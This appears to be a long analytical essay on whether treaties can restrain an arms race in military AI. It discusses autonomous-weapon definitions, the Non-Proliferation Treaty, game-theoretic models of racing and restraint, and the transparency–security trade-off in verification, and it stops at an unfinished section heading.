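# Whether treaties can contain an arms race in military AI

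## Military AI, arms races and the case against relying on treaties

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning or command. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also lists cyber operations, logistics and surveillance in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject.

Governments have discussed limits on some military AI systems for years, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, and many of them want a treaty. Any such treaty would probably let its members leave after giving notice, as arms treaties generally do. Critics doubt that it could restrain states that see AI as the key to military advantage. Defenders reply that membership changes a state's calculations, because it brings information, benefits and penalties that the state would not otherwise receive. Both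 sides base their arguments largely on the history of nuclear weapons.

### An autonomous weapon, a targeting adviser and nuclear command

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when its sensors detect something nearby that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know in advance exactly who or what it will hit (ICRC, 2026). Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems, which generally run on simple rule-based software, can qualify.

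The first difficulty for a treaty on autonomous weapons is defining them. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a definition by consensus under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on these systems. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), finds this looser than earlier drafts, which referred to "functionally integrated" components. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor in a network might count as part of a weapon merely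 because it could contribute to an attack. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks confirmed that the test is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers intended. An inspector would therefore have to establish what a system could do, which is much harder than observing what it has done.

The UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield when they renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the air-defence example, and it suggests that whether such weapons are already in use depends heavily on which systems a speaker counts as autonomous.

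Decision-support systems, by contrast, are certainly in use. These are programs that gather data and recommend targets or weapons to a human commander. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, 20 people using Maven in a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The American admiral Brad Cooper insisted in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

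If they do, Maven is not an autonomous weapon on the ICRC's definition, and a treaty banning autonomous weapons would not cover it. Yet the ICRC also worries about people relying too much on what such systems recommend. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) therefore examines the two technologies side by side, including how each affects the decision to use force. An army could turn a decision support system into something close to an autonomous weapon by changing a procedure, for instance by giving officers only a few seconds to approve each target. This is difficult for a treaty to address because nobody outside that army would see any new hardware.

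AI in nuclear command raises a different problem. Governments find it easy to disavow the familiar danger of an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon by itself. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have still made no formal commitment to renounce such applications. A ban on automated launch also wouldn't cover the ways AI could mislead the people in charge. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describe a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. The shared interest in restraint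 is unusually strong here, and few states would need to agree. But nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and it is hard to imagine foreign inspectors examining the software.

### What makes a build-up an arms race

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Two states that buy the same technology at the same time are not necessarily racing. Each may want to reduce the number of staff it needs, or may be arming against a different enemy.

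A treaty that limits both countries removes part of China's reason for building a system if China is building it because the United States has one, but limiting the United States changes little if China would have built it anyway.

The ICRC says that an arms race in military AI is under way. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is a little more guarded, describing fierce competition "or even" an arms race. She cites President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. These statements are good evidence that both governments want to lead, but weaker evidence that either is buying particular weapons because of what the other has bought, which is what a treaty would have to interrupt. AI is also hard to count. Perry World House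 argues that armed forces gain more from fitting a technology into their training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it. If so, much of the competition takes place inside organisations, where a rival cannot count it as it would missiles.

### Treaties, declarations and confidence-building measures

States can respond to a race with several kinds of agreement, and the debate often runs them together.

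A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. States usually ratify it through their own constitutional procedures and normally have to follow its rules if they want to leave. A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do or avoid. Breaking it may be embarrassing, but it is not a breach of law. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a political declaration.

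Confidence-building measures are more modest still. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, to lower the risk of accidental escalation. Her current example is the regular dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting AI incidents that the American government announced after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Neither step limits what the two countries may build, and neither includes verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) or enforcement. Lonergan concludes that they are not arms control. They could still prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, which a treaty limiting the number of weapons might fail to do.

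Some texts fall between these categories. The elements the experts agreed on in September 2026 are meant for a possible future instrument, and their legal form remains open. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the CCW's members did agree in November to open a path towards an international agreement, though the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept a binding one.

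### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, is the usual model for a treaty that tries to stop a weapon from spreading. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) explains that these states may not transfer their weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and members in a position to share peaceful technology undertake to do so. Every member, including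 the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarming. Any member may leave after giving notice and stating its reasons.

The NPT's bargain would be difficult to copy for military AI. Its drafters could use nuclear explosions, which were visible and could be dated, to distinguish states that had the weapon from states that did not. No comparable event shows that a state has military AI. The NPT also places its heaviest duties on states without the weapon, whereas a treaty to contain a military AI race would have to bind the states furthest ahead, so treaties between the great powers are at least as relevant a precedent.

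### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on treaties has five premises.

1. **Rivalry rewards arming.** A state that builds military AI gains an advantage if its rival holds back, and avoids falling behind if its rival does not.
2. **Cheating is hard to see.** A state can develop or use forbidden AI without others finding out in time.
3. **Exit is lawful.** A state that no longer wants to comply can withdraw without breaking the treaty.
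4. **States have used the exit.** Withdrawal has happened, including from treaties on nuclear arms.
5. **Great powers prefer gains now.** They value a military lead today above the later benefits of mutual restraint.

The sceptic concludes that treaties on military AI cannot hold, because a government with a motive to arm can do so secretly or openly and would lose little either way.

The premise about cheating has the most specific support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a system's behaviour that experts would generally accept.

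Sceptics can cite Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, on the weakness of penalties. The paper considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI rather than a ban on weapons, but the problem of compliance is similar. Finke argues that unless members can physically halt each other's AI development, a great power's main reason to comply is the damage to its reputation if it doesn't. A government that believes the winner in AI wins everything may not give its reputation much weight.

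Even if all five premises are true, "cannot hold" is too strong a conclusion. The right to leave is compatible with nobody leaving. North Korea's disputed departure from the NPT proves that exit can happen, but a list of departures means little without a count of the states that could have left and stayed. There is also some tension between the premises. If a state could cheat without risk of discovery, it would have little reason to withdraw openly and draw attention to itself. Open withdrawals therefore suggest that detection, or the fear of it, sometimes matters. (They do not prove it, since a state may also leave because it wants to test or display a weapon in public.)

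### The institutional argument

Supporters of treaties assume the same rivalry but argue that an institution, such as a treaty with an inspectorate and regular meetings, can change the rivals' calculation in three ways.

1. **What states know.** Inspections, exchanges of data and notifications show each side whether the other is complying, and give warning if it is not.
2. **What states gain.** Members can receive technology, trade or protection from accidents that they would lose outside the treaty.
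3. **What states lose.** A state that cheats or leaves may face sanctions, a damaged reputation and rivals who are now free to arm as well.

The conclusion is conditional: a treaty can hold where these changes outweigh what a state expects to gain by arming.

Defenders of treaties hope to verify compliance by tracking hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites Baker's (2023) argument that verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on physical inputs such as chips, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. But the review also notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it without repeating the training. Hardware controls seem better suited to limiting the largest AI projects than to checking whether a particular drone chooses its own targets.

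The argument about losses depends on circumstances that may change. Finke expects reputation to count for more if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, which he considers uncertain. He also attributes the NPT's inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control, to the signatories' strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments that saw military AI mainly as an opportunity would have less reason to admit inspectors.

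Perry World House disputes the common complaint that AI moves too fast for diplomacy. It argues that the speed that matters for reducing risk is how quickly armed forces can absorb the technology, which takes years. Maven's history roughly fits this view, since several years passed between the Army's demonstration and the 2026 campaign. But Perry World House is writing about AI in the nuclear domain, where it sees more room for cooperation than elsewhere. It also doubts that the Cold War's treaty-based approach can be rebuilt for three nuclear powers of comparable weight.

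The hardest problem for the institutional argument is that states design the institutions. A government that does not want constraints can refuse to join, or insist on weak inspections and an easy exit. An institution may then look effective only because its members had already decided to do what it requires.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For a treaty to hold, the main rivals must remain members and mostly comply. To contain an arms race, it must also lead them to build less than they would have without it. Historians can usually establish whether states stayed and complied, but evidence of a treaty's effect on what they built is always indirect, because no one can observe what they would have built without it.

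| Claim | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry rewards arming | Rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades still do best by arming | Rivals able to arm have kept to mutual limits for long periods |
| Cheating is hard to see | Inspectors missed serious violations for years, or cannot tell permitted AI from forbidden AI in trials | Inspectors detect violations early without learning military secrets |
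| Exit is lawful | Treaty texts leave the decision to the departing state | Treaty texts forbid exit, or other states can lawfully block it |
| States have used the exit | A large share of the states with a motive to leave did so | Most states with the motive and the means stayed |
| Great powers prefer gains now | Powers abandoned limits once they had, or expected, a lead | Powers accepted costly limits while they were ahead |
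| Institutions change behaviour | Members arm less than otherwise similar non-members | Members and similar non-members behave alike |

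## Why rivals arm when both would gain from restraint

Two governments can race to build military AI even when both expect the race to cost them a great deal and leave neither safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations, which differ in how much a treaty could help.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to arm or hold back. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are arbitrary.

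In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best if it arms while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by arming whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents limits on autonomous weapons as this kind of game. The player is a defence minister whose laboratories already fly autonomous strike drones, and who must choose between a verifiable limit and acceleration.

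*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) takes the stag hunt from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state gains here by arming against a rival that holds back. A would arm only if it feared that B was about to arm. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will do the same. The confidence A needs depends heavily on how bad it would be to be unarmed against an armed rival. If that outcome were worth −8 instead of 0, A would have to be about 82 per cent sure that B would hold back.

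In deadlock, at least one state prefers an arms race to mutual restraint. Here, state A prefers the race, while state B has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |

A would turn down a mutual limit even if inspectors could guarantee that B would comply.

Governments sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money only to end up in the same position as before. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

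### The security dilemma

A state can have good reason to fear a rival that only wants to be left alone. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. The Germans regarded their colonies and commerce as hostages to the British navy, whatever Britain intended.

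The dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is probably hard to make with military AI. Software that helps an air-defence crew pick out incoming missiles may differ little from software that helps a bomber crew choose targets, and a rival would not see either program.

Jervis gives most weight to the fear of being exploited. A state that could survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before responding. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had that time, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. In the same way, people who disagree about AI treaties often disagree about how dangerous it would be to discover a year or two late that a rival had gone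 ahead.

### Promises that a state will later want to break

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational governments fight even though war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement both prefer. One reason may be a commitment problem, in which a bargain would benefit both sides but at least one would have an incentive to break it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to share the town for years doesn't solve this, because the victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

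A shift in power can create a similar problem between states. Suppose that a rising state's chance of winning a war will increase from p₁ this year to p₂ next year and then stay there. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war relative to the yearly value of what the two states dispute. The discount factor, δ, is how much a state values next year relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rise is from 50 to 70 per cent and c is 0.5, a declining state attacks when δ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5. Patience makes an attack more likely here because a patient government cares more about its weaker position later.

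*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops such AI.

A treaty can't remove the commitment problem because, as Jervis puts it, leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". But it can weaken the motive for acting early if it slows the shift in power, which narrows the gap between p₁ and p₂.

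### When restraint survives repetition

Unlike the gunslingers, most rivals expect to survive a betrayal and deal with each other again. Each side can therefore make its restraint depend on the other's, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. The harshest way to do this is to hold back until the rival arms and then arm permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

A state that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every period. Discounted, the total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once, while its rival is still holding back, and 1 in every period after that. Its total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

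3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating after one period. If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheat collects 5 four times before the punishment begins. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor must be at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84. The same government, with a discount factor of 0.7, would keep the bargain if cheating were detected after one period but break it if detection took four.

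Other changes to the game also make restraint harder to sustain. In the last two rows below, a side that cheats successfully gains a permanent lead and keeps collecting 5 forever.

| Change to the game | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Arming alone pays 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| Cheating goes unseen for four periods | 0.84 |
| Cheating has a 25 per cent chance of winning a permanent lead | 0.67 |
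| Cheating has a 50 per cent chance of winning a permanent lead | No value below 1 is enough |

### Four kinds of short-term incentive

Sceptics say that great powers prefer immediate gains to the later benefits of restraint. This claim could mean several things, and a treaty can do more about some than others.

One reason rivals arm is that their leaders expect to leave office soon. Suppose that a president values next year at 95 per cent of this one, has an 80 per cent chance of still being in power then, and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is high enough to sustain restraint if inspectors catch cheating at once, but not if they take four years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions the four-year American election cycle as a reason short-term decisions may depart from a country's long-term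 interest. The argument is weaker for China, where Xi Jinping faces no term limit.

Expected first-mover gains raise the reward for arming while a rival holds back, so even a patient leader may arm. The ambitions in China's current five-year plan suggest that Beijing expects large gains from leading, but they don't show how much of those gains would disappear if the United States caught up a year later.

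Inspectors could do more about slow detection than about any other incentive to arm. American officials had a related worry when they proposed the incident channel announced in September 2026. According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. But a government can report accidents without revealing forbidden programmes, so the channel would do little to expose cheating sooner.

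The greatest threat to restraint is a leader who hopes to win outright. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" may be only a slogan. Taken literally, it puts the two countries in the gunslingers' position. Even a one-in-two chance of a permanent lead would then make restraint impossible to sustain, however patient the two countries were.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could win in this sense. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically or militarily important work at least as well as people. He argues that even AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender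 could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. So even a country with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a president who wrongly expected a decisive victory would have the same incentive to race as one who was right.

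### Trachtenberg's case for deadlock

Patience and inspections do not help if one rival prefers the race. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, makes a similar claim about nuclear arms control in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it. In his view, they have no interest in mutual restraint because their military build-ups serve that aim. As evidence, he cites Vladimir Putin's description of an "irreconcilable struggle" over the new order, repeated Soviet and Russian cheating, and the growth of Soviet missile forces after a 1972 treaty restricted missile defences.

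Cheating doesn't show whether the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, because arming alone is the best outcome in both. Trachtenberg's account of the 1972 treaty even suggests that the two sides were not in complete deadlock. He says that Moscow used the treaty to slow American technology in areas where the Soviet Union was behind. If so, Moscow valued limits on its rival, and a state that values such limits may accept limits on itself to get them.

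Fearon's argument about war raises another difficulty for Trachtenberg. Both sides lose something by fighting, so Fearon criticises scholars for assuming that rational states can face a deadlock in which no bargain is better for both than war. Arms races are expensive too, so even if China would reject equal limits, both sides might prefer unequal limits, or a trade involving some other dispute, to an open-ended race. Trachtenberg would need to show that no such bargain exists, and a clash of overall aims doesn't establish that.

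The lack of interest in arms control may also have a less permanent cause. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that leaders don't yet see failing to agree as very harmful. During the Cold War, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to persuade them. He adds that a government which seems eager for a deal invites the other side to demand political concessions, so both may avoid pursuing an agreement that would benefit them. On this view, a frightening incident could make leaders more willing to negotiate, whereas the deadlock Trachtenberg describes would last as long as Russia and China kept their ambitions.

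Some of that fear already exists about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. Lonergan notes that the Chinese government affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China had already warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts.

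These statements suggest that the two governments' interests do not conflict on everything. Trachtenberg favours keeping lines of communication open, though he expects talks to expose more disagreements than they resolve. His argument is most plausible when applied to a general lead in military technology, which China may want because it would weaken the United States, and least plausible when applied to an AI error in a nuclear command system, which would benefit neither government.

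Yet fear of a shared disaster doesn't always produce restraint. Jervis observes that if mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both sides, they are playing Chicken. Each then has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* similarly warns that officials might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

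### Formal models of AI races

Several researchers have used mathematical models to study how far such fears would restrain a race. The models mostly concern AGI or superintelligence rather than particular weapons, and their conclusions depend on assumptions about the disaster.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the earliest of these models, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its level of safety wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which runs from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

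"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can gain an advantage by skimping on precautions. Suppose that capability and precautions matter about equally, and that no team knows how capable anyone is. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which the paper calls an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Information can increase the risk. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that sees a close competitor has a strong reason to cut corners.

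That result is weak evidence against inspections, because the teams in this model have no agreement to inspect, move only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the players react and reach the opposite conclusion about transparency. They model two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

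If the risk is low, the firms race. If the risk is high enough, a permanent race is unstable, because the leader would gain by pausing for a while even against a rival that never stops. Between these levels, it is stable for both firms to race, but also for both to slow to the pace of safety research, which they prefer. This middle region runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. The region's width is therefore (1 − g)β. An agreement could matter most in this region, since each firm will slow down if it expects the other to.

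In Fudenberg and Koh's results, as in the simple calculation about repeated games, patience and quick detection favour restraint. When firms can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint at moderate levels of risk survives only if the delay before release is short enough. In *Racing to Ruin (2026)*, firms facing high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals do, but they end up in a war of attrition when they cannot observe each other well.

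*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* presents a much bleaker model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each would suffer just as much from a rival's AI as from its own, so letting the rival go first offers no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses makes itself safer. The incentive to hold back therefore depends largely on whether a state's restraint lowers the danger it faces or only changes who causes it.

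Work at the research organisation RAND suggests that countries may race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that the risks involved could support cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries with the same information, exactly one of which will develop AGI. The countries tend to accelerate development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

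Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing believe, a race would also be extremely dangerous, and states that care most about survival should prefer mutual restraint. But Fearon (1995) doubts that two states would have much trouble coordinating in a stag hunt, since they could simply talk. The United States and China have talked about AI and are still competing fiercely, so either they don't both see the race as a stag hunt or neither believes what the other says.

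Roussel and colleagues show how the same two states could move from one game to another. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let C be the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. If the loser keeps some benefits, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

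The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public, but much weaker evidence of concern among the people who decide what armies buy. The model also treats each state as a single actor that makes one decision, which leaves out domestic politics and repeated decisions.

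### What the models cannot show

None of these models can show which game the United States and China are playing, because researchers choose the payoffs and the conclusions follow from them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another online essay, makes this unusually plain by giving readers sliders for their own estimates of the probability of doom.

It is also uncertain how much of this work applies to the systems a treaty on military AI would cover. The case for restraint usually relies on the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both sides. AI in nuclear command could plausibly cause one, but a better targeting program or a cheaper autonomous drone probably couldn't. For such systems, the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, or even deadlock, seems a better starting point than the stag hunt.

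Leaders' statements are poor evidence of their payoffs. Jervis notes that a state hoping for cooperation should understate what it would gain by exploiting its rival and exaggerate what it would gain from mutual restraint. A state planning to cheat has the same incentive. Leaders' response to an offer of mutual limits with perfect inspection would reveal more, because a government that prefers the race would refuse, while one that is merely afraid would accept. But a government can avoid that test as long as it can plausibly claim that the other side's compliance can't be verified.

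## Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

When a government says it can't verify a rival's compliance, the difficulty is often real, though the claim may be an excuse. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state isn't building a forbidden weapon may also see things that would help an enemy defeat that state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control.

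Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for the shortage of arms treaties, but Coe and Vaynman think it explains too little, because a state that wants to prove its innocence could let its rival inspect it. Inspectors cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. If they could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, whether or not the two governments trusted each other. That leaves the question of why states refuse to let them in.

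### A model of arming and monitoring

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm and state A can monitor it. (Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.) In every period, the two states divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in total. A can make B an offer or take costly action, such as sanctions, an attack or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then spend k trying to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public immediately, because B wants to use its new strength to bargain for more. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ.

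Without a deal, B arms as long as the weapons are worth the cost, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. With a deal, A offers B a better settlement in return for restraint, and withdraws it on discovering that B has cheated. If A relies only on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here δ is the discount factor, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total the two states save by avoiding the arming or conflict that would follow its collapse. G is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if A caught and punished it.

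The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks. A can reward B with at most S, and B loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone sees it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1 and G is 6. The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.47. If A detects one failed attempt in five (τ = 0.2), the left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × S, or 0.266S, so the surplus must be at least about 1.8. If A detects only one in fifty, the left-hand side falls to 0.112S and the surplus must be at least about 4.2. The disputed issues are worth 20 over all periods, so the poorer detection raises the surplus a deal must produce from about 9 per cent of that total to 21 per cent.

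Military AI probably resembles the second case more than the first, because a satellite can't photograph a software project. The prize may also be larger. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could significantly amplify a state's power, which in the model means a larger G. If G were 12 instead of 6, the surplus needed at the better detection rate would rise from 1.8 to 3.9.

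Inspections increase τ, but they may also show A where B is weak. A deal with inspections must therefore satisfy a second condition, in addition to a version of the first that allows for A attacking while B is exposed:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1−λ)C] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

W is what A could get by starting a conflict while B is open to inspection. N is what B would have after arming successfully, and C is what B would have if it threw the inspectors out but its first attempt to arm failed. The 1 is the value of the disputed issues in the current period, and 1/(1−δ) is their value over all periods. A settlement can satisfy both states only if what A could get by exploiting the inspections and what B could get by ending them and arming add up to no more than there is to share.

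With the earlier numbers, and with N at 11 and C at 5, throwing the inspectors out and arming is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5), or about 5.2, to B. The condition then holds as long as W is no more than about 14.5. If A would expect 13 from a conflict without inspections, the inspectors can raise that figure by about 1.5 before the deal fails.

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would know as soon as B started, so it would be no worse off than without a deal. This result assumes that B can't achieve much in a single period, before A can react. People who expect one sudden breakthrough in AI to settle the contest would reject that assumption.

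In the appendix, B keeps inspectors out when there is no deal, even though everyone knows it is arming, because secrecy protects it in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is hiding a weapon.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

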